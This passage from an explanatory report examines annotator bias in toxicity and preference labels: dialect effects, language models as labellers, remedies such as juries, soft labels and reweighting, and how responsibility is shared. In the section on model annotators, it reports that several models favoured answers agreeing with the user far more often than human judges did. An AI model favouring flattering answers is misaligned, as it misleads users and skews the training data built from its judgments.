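where *q* is an answer's real quality, $\delta$ is 1 if the answer has some feature, such as mainstream English, and 0 if it doesn't, and $\theta_k$ is the annotator's bias towards that feature. If every $\theta_k$ falls by 0.4 and the quality of every answer with the feature rises by 0.4, all the predicted votes stay the same. The data can show that one annotator is more biased than another, but not whether they all share a bias or the feature really makes answers better.

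An experiment could isolate the effect of dialect on preference labels by controlling what annotators see. Speakers of African American English (AAE) would first write AAE versions of a set of answers. Half of the annotators, chosen at random, would compare an answer in mainstream English with one in AAE. The others would compare the same two answers with both in mainstream English, so their labels could not reflect any reaction to dialect. The researchers would then put the AAE version back before training.

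The researchers would then train reward models on each set of labels, using several base models and repeating each run several times. They would measure how much higher each reward model scored the mainstream version of the same content than the dialect version. If the average gap was 0.5 when annotators saw the dialect and 0.2 when they didn't, their reactions to the dialect would account for 0.3, or 60 per cent of the gap. The remaining 0.2 would come from the base models or the choice of answers, and comparing base models would show how much this remainder varied between them. Whether the 0.3 counts as bias would still depend on the chosen standard, so some annotators should be AAE speakers.

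Ferrara and colleagues had to simulate their annotators because they knew of no public preference dataset that both identifies its annotators and contains answers marked for gender or race.

### Language models as annotators

Developers increasingly use language models instead of people to choose the better answer. Shapira and colleagues see their results as support for this, because feedback from rules or models might avoid annotators' biases. However, Bharadwaj and colleagues found that the models they tested favoured answers that agree with the user more than people did. GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet preferred the flattering answer about 75 to 85 per cent of the time, compared with about 50 per cent for human judges. The test for this bias used only 100 questions, and newer models have since replaced all three.

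Models of this kind have usually been trained on preference labels themselves, so they may pass on an exaggerated version of earlier annotators' tastes. They may also add tendencies from pretraining, as Christian and colleagues' reward models did. A developer who sees only the final labels can't tell which has happened.

Models' judgments also resemble some groups' labels more than others'. *The Ghost Annotator* (2026) compared models' content-moderation judgments with those of people in ten demographic groups. When the models' profiles came from three datasets other than the people's, the models were consistently closest to women aged 30 to 50 from Oceania and furthest from men aged 18 to 30 from sub-Saharan Africa. When both came from the same dataset, the closest groups varied from model to model.

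Telling a model to answer as a member of a particular group does not reliably fix this. In *LLM-as-a-Demographic* (2026), adding a demographic profile moved all of a model's ratings up or down, in a direction that had little to do with the group. For politeness, the models' ratings were too low without a profile, averaging 0.38 compared with 0.58 for people, so profiles that raised the ratings brought them closer to the group's. For offensiveness, the more a profile raised the ratings, the worse they matched the group's (*r* = −0.93). A developer who checked only politeness might conclude that the model had learned the group's point of view. Some of the improvement that Wang and colleagues found when they gave models demographic profiles could also come from an overall shift in ratings.

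As with a single annotator, averaging many labels from one model does not remove its bias. Using several models helps only if their errors differ. Demir and colleagues used a language model to decide when race or gender should affect an answer, and judged whether their training had worked by the median score of three other models. The median would not correct a bias that all three shared.

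## What reduces the bias, and at what cost

A developer can try to reduce annotator bias by choosing different annotators, changing how they label, keeping each annotator's label rather than only the aggregate, or correcting the trained model. Most of the measured gains are small, and every remedy still requires someone to decide whose judgment to use as the standard.

### Recruiting in-group annotators

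*ModelCitizens* took 2,520 machine-written posts about eight social groups and added invented conversations around many of them, for a total of 6,822 items. Three in-group and three out-group annotators rated how toxic each item would be to the group it was about. The two sides labelled 27.5 per cent of items differently.

The outsiders overrated the toxicity of posts about Black people, LGBTQ+ people and women, but underrated it for posts about Asian people. Telling them to be stricter or more lenient would therefore correct one error and worsen the other.

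The researchers then trained the same small language model, Llama 3.1 8B, on three versions of the labels. They tested it on 669 items, using the in-group labels as the correct answers.

| Labels used for training | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 64.3% |
| Out-group annotators' | 72.3% |
| Majority of both sides | 74.9% |
| In-group annotators' | 75.2% |

Training on any of these labels produced most of the improvement. The model trained on in-group labels beat the one trained on mixed-majority labels by 0.3 percentage points, or two items out of 669. It beat the one trained on out-group labels by about 19 items, but it had the advantage of being tested on in-group labels. The mixed majority was also half in-group, unlike an ordinary crowd.

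Paying annotators costs little, but finding enough of them is harder. The annotators earned at least $16 an hour for a session of about 25 to 28 minutes, so wages came to roughly $6,000 if each of the 828 did one session. But if a developer wants three in-group labels on each of 10,000 posts about a small group and can recruit 60 of its members, each member has to judge 500 posts, many of which insult them, and the labels still reflect the habits of only 60 people.

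### Reflection before labelling

Munir, Mothilal and Ahmed (2026), in *Activating the Annotator*, tested whether annotators judge differently after thinking about their own position. One group first read a short story about a public dispute, such as a town meeting on housing for migrants. A chatbot then asked them up to five questions about their connection to the subject and turned the answers into a first-person account, which they could consult while labelling. A control group labelled the same posts without the story or the chatbot. The 104 participants each rated ten posts from a set of 30, which were written so that readers with different backgrounds would plausibly disagree.

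The average harm rating was 3.12 out of 5 after reflection and 2.78 without it (*p* = 0.029). Annotators agreed less after reflection, with an entropy of 2.05 bits in the ratings for a post, compared with 1.88 without it. Entropy is 0 when everyone gives the same answer and 2.32 when answers are split evenly among the five options.

Munir and colleagues count the extra disagreement as a success, because they want to record the full range of readings. They also treat it as evidence that annotators weren't just giving the answers the researchers seemed to want. That inference is weak, since pressure felt by only some annotators would raise both the average and the spread. The annotators' written reasons are better evidence. In a sample of 240, 50.8 per cent of the reasons given after reflection drew on the annotator's own experience, group or familiarity with such rhetoric, compared with 20.8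 per cent of those given without it.

The study had no reference labels for comparison, so these results don't show that the labels became less biased. Ratings of posts about religion were 0.8 points higher after reflection, while ratings of posts about gender hardly differed. With only six to ten posts per topic, that difference could be due to chance. If the difference is real, a classifier trained on these labels would become stricter about religion but not about gender.

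The median session took 51 minutes instead of 44. Several annotators also disclosed experiences of discrimination, and Munir and colleagues say that anyone using the method at scale should count this emotional labour as a burden on workers. A developer who then takes a majority vote would place this burden on workers but discard much of the added disagreement.

### Soft labels and one output per annotator

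The simplest way to keep disagreement is a soft label, which is the share of annotators who chose each answer. If two out of three annotators call a comment toxic, the training target is 0.67 instead of 1. With log loss, this is equivalent to training on the three votes separately. Soft labels take almost no extra work if the developer has each annotator's labels, and they let a deployer remove comments that, say, a third of annotators would find toxic. At a threshold of 0.5, though, the deployer would still remove only comments that most annotators would find toxic.

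A soft label also doesn't show why annotators disagreed. *Not All Subjectivity Is the Same!* (Khurana, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) contrasts "take this bitch out", which might be a threat or might be about a dog, with "I hate boomers", which everyone understands but not everyone considers hate speech. More context could settle the first disagreement, but the second requires a decision about whose view counts. A soft label of 0.5 would look the same for both.

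A classifier can instead predict each annotator's label. Mostafazadeh Davani, Díaz and Prabhakaran (2021), in *Dealing with Disagreements*, trained one on the Gab posts from the stereotype study, each labelled by about three of the 18 research assistants. Like Orlikowski and colleagues' basic model, it has a shared network and an output layer for each annotator. Training on a post updates the shared network and the output layers of the annotators who labelled it. For a new post, each of the 18 layers predicts a label, and the classifier outputs the majority label.

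The new classifier's F1 score against the majority label was 59.5, compared with 57.3 for an ordinary classifier trained on majority labels. On the 1,945 posts where the two disagreed, the new classifier avoided about 1,130 false positives and introduced about 240. It also missed about 430 hateful posts that the ordinary classifier had caught, and caught about 150 that the ordinary one had missed. The gain came mostly from flagging fewer posts, so raising the ordinary classifier's threshold might have achieved some of it.

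On six emotion-labelling tasks, the method did better on two and worse on four. After the researchers dropped annotators with fewer than 1,000 labels, it did better on four and worse on two, though the ranges overlapped. Training took only 22 minutes instead of 20, but the method needs many labels from each annotator. The research assistants had labelled about 4,800 posts each, whereas many crowd workers label only a few dozen, too few to train a separate output layer. *Beyond Majority Voting* (2026) reduces this problem by grouping annotators who tend to agree and training one model per group, which worked better on its datasets than either majority labels or one model per person.

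On the Gab posts, the average variance of the predicted votes was 0.170 when the majority prediction was wrong and 0.049 when it was right, so a deployer could send posts with divided predictions to a human moderator.

### Choosing a jury

*Jury Learning* (Gordon, Patel and colleagues, 2022) lets the developer choose whose predicted ratings count. Its model learned from 107,620 comments, each rated from 0 (not toxic) to 4 by five people from a pool of 17,280. It predicts an annotator's rating of a new comment from the text, the groups the annotator belongs to and a set of numbers learned for that person.

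The developer specifies the makeup of a 12-person jury, for example six women and six men. The program draws 100 juries with that makeup, averages the 12 predicted ratings in each, and takes the median of the 100 averages. A median of 1 or more counts as toxic.

Suppose the predicted ratings of a comment average 1.4 among women and 0.8 among men. A jury with *w* women then gives

$$\frac{1.4w + 0.8(12-w)}{12} = 0.8 + 0.05w$$

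which reaches 1 when *w* is 4. The comment stays up if the developer seats three women and comes down if the developer seats four. Nothing in the data says which jury is right. Gordon and colleagues accept that a developer who picks racist jurors will get a racist classifier, and they want organisations to publish their juries' composition so that others can object.

The predictions missed individual ratings by 0.61 points on average, compared with 0.90 for an ordinary classifier. With only group information, the error was 0.81, so most of the improvement came from information about individual annotators. Among racial groups, the average error fell most for Black annotators, from 1.12 to 0.65.

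Gordon and colleagues then asked moderators of online communities to compose juries. On average, the share of non-White members in the 16 usable juries was 2.9 times the share among the dataset's annotators. The juries reversed 13.6 per cent of an ordinary classifier's decisions. Not all of these reversals came from the choice of jurors, because the jury model also predicts ratings more accurately. Separating the two effects would require running the same model with a jury whose makeup matches that of the dataset's annotators.

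To fill seats by race or sexual orientation, a developer must record this information about annotators. Gordon and colleagues warn that attackers might recover the information from a dataset or link it to other records. Xu and Jurgens say that when a model has little data about a subgroup, its predictions may reflect stereotypes of the group instead of its members' views.

*AnnoBERT* (Yin, Agarwal and colleagues, 2022) avoids demographic questions by describing each annotator with ten numbers estimated from past labels, much as a film service infers a customer's taste. This protects privacy better, but the developer cannot check whether a particular group has any influence.

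### Equal weight for each group

Another option is to train a separate classifier on each group's labels and give every classifier one vote, however many annotators the group had. In *Whose Preferences?*, Agis Lerner, Ash and colleagues (2024) tried this with pairs of similar comments about different groups, such as two religions. Annotators judged whether it would be unfair to delete one comment and keep the other. The researchers trained classifiers for nine groups defined by gender, race, age or politics, and compared the classifiers' majority vote with a single classifier trained on everyone's labels.

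They tested both on 24 combinations of characteristics. The group vote was significantly better for nine and significantly worse for none. Balanced accuracy rose from 63.0 to 68.4 per cent for White annotators as a whole and from 56.5 to 60.5 per cent for non-White annotators, but people under 38 saw no gain.

White annotators gained at least as much as non-White ones, which suggests that equal weight was not the main cause, since it should have helped the groups with the fewest labels most. Combining several classifiers often improves accuracy however the developer divides the data, so a comparison with classifiers trained on random groups of the same sizes, like the one Orlikowski and colleagues used, would show how much the social groups contribute.

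"Equal weight" also depends on how the developer draws the groups. With three political groups and two for each of the other characteristics, politics gets three of the nine votes and gender gets two. The labels record what annotators thought the "average American" would say rather than their own opinions, because the older data needed for training mostly lacked personal opinions. One of the 24 combinations, older non-White Republican women, contained only five annotators. That is too few to represent a group, and such a rare combination of details could help someone identify them.

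### Correcting the model or its labels

A developer who already has a biased dataset can try to stop the classifier from using dialect. Xia, Field and Tsvetkov (2020), in *Demoting Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, used adversarial training for this. In its usual form, a second network tries to guess from the classifier's internal numbers whether a text is in African American English (AAE), while the classifier learns to predict toxicity in a way that makes the guess fail. The classifier's training minimises

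$$L_{\text{toxicity}} - \lambda L_{\text{dialect}}$$

where each *L* is a prediction error and λ sets how much weight the second network's failure gets.

Xia and colleagues report a substantial fall in the false positive rate for AAE with little loss of accuracy. In *Challenges in Automated Debiasing for Toxic Language Detection*, Zhou, Sap and colleagues (2021) call the same work's improvements in fairness small. Even if the method worked completely, the faulty labels would remain and their effect would be spread thinly over all authors. It could also do harm, because a classifier that can't recognise AAE has no way to learn which words are friendly in that dialect.

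Zhou and colleagues compared other methods on the 2018 Twitter dataset. One trains the full classifier together with a small model whose only input is dialect, so that the full classifier learns what dialect can't explain, and then discards the small model. Another trains only on the third of the tweets that were hardest for a classifier to learn.

The researchers also changed the labels. They used GPT-3, a language model from 2020, to rewrite tweets in African American English (AAE) as white-aligned English. If annotators had called a tweet toxic but a classifier labelled the rewritten version harmless, the researchers relabelled the original as harmless. This changed 954 of 8,260 toxic AAE labels. Three of the researchers checked 50 of the changes and agreed with 84 per cent on average.

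| Training method | False positive rate, AAE | Flagged: African American users | Flagged: white users | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 16.8% | 12.6% | 7.2% | 92.3 |
| With a dialect-only model | 16.1% | 12.6% | 7.5% | 92.3 |
| Hardest third of tweets | 13.7% | 11.7% | 6.4% | 92.6 |
| Relabelled tweets | 12.7% | 10.6% | 6.9% | 91.6 |

The two middle columns come from tweets by people who had stated their race. Training on the hardest tweets reduced dialect bias but only narrowed the gap between Black and white users from 5.4 to 5.3 percentage points. Relabelling cut the gap to 3.7.

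Zhou and colleagues conclude that correcting labels works much better than correcting the model. It plausibly works better, but the evidence is weak. If African American users wrote 9 per cent of the 12,000 test tweets, matching their share of the participants, the fall from 12.6 to 10.6 per cent amounts to about 22 tweets. Changing any 954 toxic AAE labels to harmless would also make a classifier less likely to label AAE tweets toxic, and the study did not test a random set for comparison. The loss in F1 might be smaller than it looks, since the test labels have the same bias as the original training labels.

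Zhou and colleagues warn against using their relabelling in practice, because GPT-3 had probably seen few varieties of AAE and can produce toxic text. They recommend translations written by people and labels from AAE speakers or experts.

Methods aimed at particular words can lower overall accuracy. When the researchers trained a classifier to rely less on swearwords, its false positive rate on tweets containing them fell from 65 to 44 per cent, but its overall accuracy also fell, from 94.2 to 89.7 per cent. Some of that drop in accuracy could again come from biased test labels.

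### Reweighting and its assumption

Reweighting leaves the labels alone and changes how much each one counts in training. *Identifying and Correcting Label Bias in Machine Learning* (2019) assumes that correct and biased labels are related by

$$y_{\text{true}}(y\mid x) \propto y_{\text{bias}}(y\mid x)\, \exp\Big\{\sum_k \lambda_k c_k(x,y)\Big\}$$

where $y_{\text{bias}}(y\mid x)$ is the chance that text *x* receives label *y* in the data, and $y_{\text{true}}$ is the chance under correct labelling. Each $c_k$ expresses a fairness requirement, and $\lambda_k$ sets the size of the correction. If the formula holds, weighting each example by the exponential term, suitably rescaled, has the same effect as training on correct labels, except that some kinds of text count for more or less than they do in the original data.

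The formula rests on a strong assumption. For a simple requirement about one group, it assumes that the bias multiplied the odds of a toxic label by the same factor for all of that group's comments. Mislabelling a fixed share of harmless comments doesn't change the odds by a constant factor. An example is group B from earlier, with 30 per cent of its harmless comments mislabelled and its toxic labels given a weight of 7/13, or about 0.54.

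| Chance the comment is toxic | Score from biased labels | Score after reweighting |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.30 | 0.19 |
| 35% | 0.55 | 0.39 |
| 50% | 0.65 | 0.50 |
| 90% | 0.93 | 0.88 |

At a threshold of 0.5, every decision is now correct, although some scores are still wrong. A deployer that removes every comment that scores above 0.15 would still remove all of group B's comments, including those certain to be harmless.

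The weight of 7/13 also depends on knowing that annotators mislabelled 30 per cent, which can't be worked out from the biased data. *Recovering from Biased Data* (2019) sets the weight so that both groups have the same share of positive labels. In moderation, that assumes both groups write harmless comments equally often. If group B's comments in the dataset really are more often abusive, perhaps because of how the developer searched for them, a model trained with this weight will classify some of the abusive ones as harmless.

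The same paper proves that another requirement, equal opportunity, can recover the best classifier under certain conditions. If "harmless" is the positive label, equal opportunity means that among comments annotators labelled harmless, the classifier leaves up the same share for each group. This equalises the groups' measured false positive rates for toxicity. It works because, in the paper's model of label bias, harmless comments are mislabelled as toxic at random and toxic comments are never mislabelled as harmless, so the comments still labelled harmless are a representative sample of the harmless ones. Also requiring equal rates among comments labelled toxic would fail, because group B's include mislabelled harmless ones.

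Real annotators may not mislabel at random, and when they don't, equal measured rates can hide the bias, as in the earlier example of false positive rates.

### A written policy as the standard

A written policy could avoid some of these difficulties. Detailed rules raise agreement among annotators and give outsiders something to dispute, and the developer doesn't have to record anyone's race or sexuality.

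The rules themselves can be biased, however, for example when they count all profanity as "offensive". In-group members could help most by reviewing the rules, since reading a few pages takes far less of their time than labelling thousands of insults. They won't always agree, and the policy's writers will still have to side with some of them over others.

In-group labels and a written policy don't have to conflict. On a test of Facebook's moderation rules, the *ModelCitizens* model's F1 score rose from 74.3 to 76.0 after training on in-group labels. But none of these studies trained one model on policy-based labels and another on in-group labels for the same comments, so they can't show how often the two standards would lead to different decisions.

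Letting selected annotators decide can also become a way to avoid writing a policy. Gordon and colleagues worry that a platform could use their own jury method to avoid taking a public position and to escape blame for what it removes.

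## Who can be held responsible for a biased label

Suppose a woman writes "I saw his ass yesterday" under a photo of an old friend, and a social network removes the comment as toxic. Suppose also that speakers of African American English (AAE) understand the sentence as harmless, and that everyone who looks into the case agrees with them. The network, which is the deployer, bought its classifier from a developer whose training data contained 200 comments with similar wording. Annotators from a labelling platform had labelled 130 of them toxic. The classifier therefore gives such comments a toxicity score of 0.65, and the network removes everything that scores above 0.5.

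No annotator saw the woman's comment, but the annotators, the labelling platform, the developer and the deployer all contributed to its removal, and each can blame the others.

### Four grounds for responsibility

Four questions help to sort out their shares:

- Control: could this party have decided differently, and would that have kept the comment up?
- Knowledge: did it know of the risk, or should it have known?
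- Benefit: what does it gain from the labels or the removals?
- Ability to repair: can it restore the comment or stop the mistake from happening again?

Control and knowledge matter most for blame. In *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society*, Cooper, Laufer and colleagues (2022) follow the philosopher Joel Feinberg in defining blame as having caused harm through a faulty action. They add that people who aren't directly responsible for a harm may still have to answer for it, for example because they can pay for it or explain what happened. Similarly, people who benefit or are able to repair the harm can have a duty to put things right even if they aren't at fault. Legal duties may differ.

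*Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) proposes a similar test, which divides responsibility by each actor's contribution, knowledge, control and capacity to prevent harm. It leaves out benefit, which on its own is the weakest of the four grounds given earlier. Readers benefit from a comment section without abuse, but nobody would hold them responsible for the removal.

### Annotators

An annotator who calls a harmless sentence toxic because of its dialect treats speakers of that dialect unfairly, and the fact that others did the same hardly excuses her. If three annotators vote on each comment and the majority label is stored, her vote also decides the label whenever the other two disagree.

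She has little control over the whole dataset, though. Suppose her vote decided the label on ten of the 200 similar comments. If she had voted the other way on all ten, 120 toxic labels would have remained, the score would have fallen from 0.65 to 0.60, and the network would still have removed the comment. The annotators controlled the result only as a group, and they worked separately.

She may also have known too little to recognise the risk. Communications Workers of America's *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine* (2025) draws on a survey of 160 US data workers and 15 interviews. In the survey, 87 per cent said they regularly received tasks for which they lacked adequate training. More than half of those given an estimated time per task said it was often too short to do the task accurately. Workers also complained of unclear evaluation criteria. The survey comes from a union campaign and covers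 many kinds of data work, so it is only a rough guide to conditions in toxicity labelling.

An annotator gains very little from any one label, since the workers earned a median of $15 an hour for 29 paid hours a week, or about $22,620 a year. She also can't repair the damage, because she never learns of the removal. If she notices a problem with the task and complains, she may lose work or break a non-disclosure agreement. In a 2015 survey cited by Denton and colleagues, 94 per cent of crowd workers had had work rejected or had not been paid for it. Clients kept the rights to the labels even when they rejected them.

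An annotator is more to blame if she understood the rules and ignored them, for instance by clicking at random or deliberately flagging every comment in AAE. She is hardly at fault for an honest mistake about an unfamiliar dialect when she was working in a hurry under vague rules.

### Bias or power

Miceli, Posada and Yang (2022) argue in *Studying Up Machine Learning Data* that talk of annotators' bias often hides the power of the people who commission the work. Managers and clients usually decide what the "true" label is, and a worker who ignores their instructions risks a ban from the platform. Yet they think research on the subject tends to assume that each item has a true label, that workers are free enough to depart from it, and that using their own judgment makes the data worse.

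Interviews with data workers in Latin America show how little freedom some of them have to object. Workers in Argentina earned about $1.80 an hour. One Venezuelan annotator was a retired woman whose monthly pension was worth about $1. People who depend this heavily on the income are unlikely to challenge a client's definition of toxicity.

Miceli and colleagues also think that the search for bias leads to the wrong remedies. In 2015, Facebook's software rejected the names of hundreds of Indigenous North Americans as not "real" and cancelled their accounts. Adding more Indigenous names to the training data might have prevented many of these errors, but it would not have settled who gets to decide what a real name is, or whether Facebook needed a real-name rule. The equivalent question about the removed comment is who decided that a mild swearword could make a sentence toxic.

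However, clients' power can't explain why people with the same instructions label the same items differently. Sap and colleagues found that annotators' ratings of the same posts varied with their racist beliefs, and Hettiachchi and colleagues found that labels for misogyny varied with annotators' politics. These results don't contradict Miceli and colleagues, who say only that several of the problems known as worker bias come from unequal power. But Miceli and colleagues don't measure how much of the variation in labels comes from clients and how much from annotators.

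Experiments that changed the instructions suggest that instructions affect how much annotators' beliefs influence their labels. In Röttger and colleagues' study, annotators agreed far more when they had detailed guidelines. Beliefs probably have the most influence when a developer's instructions leave more to the annotator's judgment, so the developer is responsible for allowing that influence even when an annotator's belief causes the biased label.

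Zhu and Rzeszotarski (2024), in *Get Their Hands Dirty, Not Mine*, divide responsibility for labeling faults between annotators and the researchers who design the task. They attribute low pay, a narrow pool of annotators, vague instructions and badly designed screens to the researchers. They attribute carelessness, malice and forbidden use of AI to the annotators. They leave a grey zone between the two, which includes the ambiguity of language.

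They illustrate the division with a project that collects examples of good chatbot answers. If the only instruction is to find "a good output from a chatbot", inconsistent labels are the researchers' fault. If annotators use ChatGPT after clear instructions not to, the annotators are at fault. But an annotator given only the vague instruction might use ChatGPT in the honest belief that this is how to find good chatbot answers. Both uses of ChatGPT look like poor work by annotators, so researchers can easily overlook their own part in the second.

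Zhu and Rzeszotarski treat ideology as a cause of bias that comes from annotators, and warn that even extremely detailed guidelines might not remove its influence. This account of the causes is reasonable, but annotators who cause bias are not always at fault. An annotator who gives her honest opinion when the task asks for it has done her job. She may deserve criticism if that opinion is prejudiced, but the developer turned it into a rule for other people's comments.

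### Labelling platforms

A labelling platform is well placed to notice biased labelling because it recruits the annotators and can compare their work across clients. *Engineered Precarities* (2026), a report by the German development agency GIZ based on more than 35 expert interviews, describes how software in this industry measures and monitors workers and can affect their pay and workloads. A platform that monitors workers this closely could also check whether its annotators flag one dialect unusually often. It earns money from every label, and it can set minimum pay and give annotators a way to question instructions.

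In its defence, the platform didn't write the question or define toxicity, and the developer may have told it little about the classifier. Appen takes roughly this position, which is obviously in its interest because it sells labelling services. In *Responsible AI Across the Value Chain* (2021), Appen tells clients who buy data from others that keeping the data unbiased is ideally a "joint responsibility", but that checking it is "ultimately up to you".

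Qian, Shaw and colleagues (2025) note in *Locating Risk* that crowdwork platforms have long denied responsibility for harm caused by how people use them. Yet a platform's design affects which tasks clients can post and what they tell workers. Prolific asks clients whether a task contains disturbing material and offers guidance on warnings, whereas Mechanical Turk offered less help of this kind. Platforms generally don't disclose what kinds of tasks they host, so outsiders can't tell how common risky tasks are.

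Qian and colleagues interviewed 23 task designers about warning workers of distressing content, not about biased labels. But the same form could also ask whether the items concern a particular group and offer the client annotators from that group.

The platform's share of the blame for the removed comment depends on what it promised the developer. If it promised annotators who knew AAE and supplied people who didn't, it bears much of the blame. If the developer asked for the cheapest available workers and got them, the developer's decision mattered more.

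### Developers

The developer has the most control over the labels. Denton and colleagues list its choices, which include how to frame the task, whom to recruit, which platform to use, whether to keep each annotator's vote and what to publish. If a dataset contains 200 similar comments, a change to the instructions can affect the labels on all of them, while an annotator affects only the labels on the comments she sees. The developer also profits from the classifier, and can relabel the data and retrain the model.

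Denton and colleagues advise developers to consider which communities a model will affect most, and which could suffer most if the annotator pool leaves them out. They concede that no pool is correct for every purpose, so a developer can choose carefully and still get biased labels. They also recommend publishing summary statistics about annotators. Two of the five authors worked at Jigsaw, which never published such statistics for its Perspective tool.

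A developer can plausibly reply that it sold a score and the platform chose to delete the comment. The developer couldn't know every community that would use the classifier or the threshold each deployer would set. Widder and Nafus (2022) repeatedly heard this kind of reasoning when they interviewed 27 AI engineers for *Dislocated Accountabilities in the AI Supply Chain*. The engineers often acknowledged possible harms but considered addressing them someone else's job.

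One of them built demonstration systems for machine translation from existing parts. He didn't take full responsibility for the open-source framework he used, because other people had written it. He also didn't consider it his job to correct biased translations, because he thought any engineer who used his work would know about bias. "I believe that the final responsibility lies at the client's side," he said. Widder and Nafus thought he was describing how the work is organised, as he saw it, and not making excuses.

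The researchers trace this attitude to modularity, the practice of building software from separate parts so that nobody has to understand all of them. Modularity makes large systems manageable, but it also encourages engineers to ignore what happens outside their own part. The interviews can't show how common the attitude is, because the researchers recruited partly through their own contacts and all but one of the engineers were men.

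The defence is stronger for someone who publishes a general training method than for someone who sells a toxicity classifier, because the seller can foresee that buyers will use it to judge people's comments. Ignorance has also become a weaker excuse. A developer who built the classifier in 2017 might not have known that annotators could misjudge AAE, but since Sap and colleagues published their study in 2019, developers of such classifiers should know to test for it.

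Widder and Nafus want developers to build closer relationships with the people before and after them in the chain, rather than expecting every engineer to foresee every harm. Here, the developer could tell the network who labelled the data, and the network could report successful appeals back to the developer.

### Deployers

The network could have prevented the removal on its own. With a threshold of 0.7 instead of 0.5, the comment would have stayed up. The network could also have sent borderline comments to a human moderator. It saves money by automating moderation, and it is the only party that can restore the comment.

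On the other hand, a higher threshold leaves more real abuse online, and the network may never have seen the labels behind the product it bought. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* explains why an organisation using AI may not know the risks it is supposed to manage. Suppliers may keep what they know confidential, they may not realise that they have created a risk, or the risk may appear only when several suppliers' parts work together. Under the paper's proposal, the organisation would still be primarily responsible, but regulators would take more account of those who shaped the risk earlier.

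But the network could have discovered the problem without seeing the labels. Suppose the classifier flags 4 per cent of harmless comments in mainstream English and 12 per cent of those in African American English. By a standard sample-size calculation, a test with about 200 harmless comments of each kind would have a four-in-five chance of detecting the difference. People who know the dialect would have to decide which comments are harmless, but a company that moderates millions of comments can afford to pay them.

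If the network tested the classifier carefully and still missed the error, it owes the woman a correction but deserves little blame. If it never tested the classifier, or ignored appeals from AAE speakers, it shares the blame with the developer.

### The problem of many hands

In 1996, Helen Nissenbaum warned that computerised systems would make it harder to hold anyone accountable. One reason was the problem of many hands, the difficulty of assigning responsibility for a result that many people helped to produce. She described three other obstacles, which she and her co-authors apply to machine learning in *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society*. Each gives someone in this case a ready excuse:

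- Developers can treat errors as unavoidable bugs. Every classifier does make mistakes, but that doesn't explain why it makes three times as many about one dialect.
- People can blame the computer. The network might tell the woman that "the algorithm" removed her comment, although its own staff chose the threshold.
- Companies can own software without accepting liability for it, for example through terms of service that disclaim responsibility.

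*Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* (2025) describes AI supply chains as a "nobody's fault" environment, in which poor records make it hard to find the source of a failure or someone able to fix it.

Involving more people doesn't necessarily make each of them less to blame. The developer is no less to blame for failing to test its labels just because the network also failed to test the classifier. Compensation, however, is a fixed sum that the parties have to divide, so when one pays more, the others pay less.

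Cooper and colleagues also draw on the political scientist Mark Bovens, who says accountability requires someone entitled to demand an explanation, judge it and perhaps impose a penalty. The woman can appeal to the network, but she has no dealings with the developer, which is more likely to know why annotators called similar comments toxic.

### Who answers for the annotators' judgment

Responsibility also depends on what the developer wanted from the annotators. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) distinguishes three roles for annotators. RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, is the usual name for training language models on preference labels, but the distinction applies to toxicity labels too.

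| Annotators' role | What they should do | Who answers for the label |
|---|---|---|
| Extension | Judge as the developer would | The developer |
| Evidence | Report a fact, or what a community thinks | Mainly the developer, though it had reason to trust the annotators |
| Authority | Decide on behalf of the public | The developer and the annotators, to some degree |

If annotators are there to apply the developer's judgment, the developer can overrule them whenever it disagrees. OpenAI largely took this approach with InstructGPT, a 2022 project to train a language model on human feedback. The researchers wrote that they were aligning the model to their own preferences. When choosing annotators, they marked down applicants who agreed with them less than 75 per cent of the time.

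Annotators who supply evidence can be right when the developer is wrong, so the developer has a reason to listen to them. Coyne counts the workers on a 2022 Anthropic project as annotators of this kind, because the researchers mostly let them decide for themselves what "helpful" and "harmless" meant. The researchers also ran a chat channel for discussing hard cases, which Coyne thinks made the workers' judgments less independent.

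Authority is the most demanding role. A lone annotator has no right to decide what other people may say. Coyne argues that a group could acquire some authority if its members were a random or representative sample of the public and the developer agreed to accept their decisions. The group would then work like a small legislature.

Coyne warns of "responsibility laundering", in which a developer claims to defer to experts or the public but keeps control. For questions of offensiveness, Coyne recommends treating labels as evidence of a community's standards and recording the share of annotators who object. If the developer of the network's classifier dropped annotators for disagreeing and kept only majority labels, it treated the annotators largely as an extension of itself, so it can't then tell the woman that the public found comments like hers toxic.

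Even when annotators' labels are real evidence, a developer who relies on them remains partly responsible for bias in them, because the developer must choose suitable annotators. A developer who asks three people unfamiliar with African American English (AAE) whether a sentence in AAE is offensive has chosen badly, even if all three answer honestly.

*Jury Learning*, Coyne's main example of authority in toxicity labelling, is also a doubtful one. The jury need not represent the public, and a model predicts the annotators' votes, so they never see the comment being judged. If the predicted votes lead to the comment's removal, the annotators did not make that decision, and the developer is still responsible for it.

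### What the records show

To decide who was at fault, an investigator would need the instructions, each annotator's vote, the method of combining votes, some information about the annotators and the deployer's threshold. CrowdWorkSheets, a framework for documenting datasets, encourages developers to record the diversity of their annotators and details of the task. Qian and colleagues report that few developers use such frameworks, partly because no formal accountability system requires them.

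Research papers usually omit much of the information about how their labels were produced. *Who Annotates in NLP?* (Kunilovskaya, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) examined 2,667 annotation tasks in 1,603 papers on language processing from 2018 to 2025. Across the whole period, authors reported how they recruited annotators for 90.4 per cent of tasks, but released guidelines for only 34.1 per cent and mentioned training for 18.7 per cent. The table shows how some of these rates changed.

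| Detail reported | 2018–2021 | 2022–2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Recruitment | 86.9% | 91.7% |
| Guidelines released | 20.1% | 39.8% |
| Annotator training | 12.9% | 21.0% |
| Specific pay rate | 18.1% | 31.8% |
| Gender | 1.0% | 8.3% |
| Age | 0.8% | 7.3% |
| Political orientation | 0.1% | 0.7% |

Authors reported annotators' political orientation for only 15 tasks in eight years. Many tasks had nothing to do with politics, but without this kind of information, readers of a hate speech dataset can't check for the effects that Sap and colleagues found.

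In 2022, the main association for language-processing research introduced a checklist that asks authors about their data and annotators. Reporting was already improving and continued to improve afterwards, but more slowly. Researchers found no evidence that the checklist had a substantial immediate effect.

A language model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, extracted the details. In a test on 41 papers, it matched the agreed human answers 79.9 per cent of the time, while two people working separately matched each other 79.2 per cent of the time. Some individual figures may therefore be wrong. The researchers searched for papers that mention annotation in the title or abstract, which probably makes the rates look better than they are across the field. The study does not cover the private datasets behind commercial filters.

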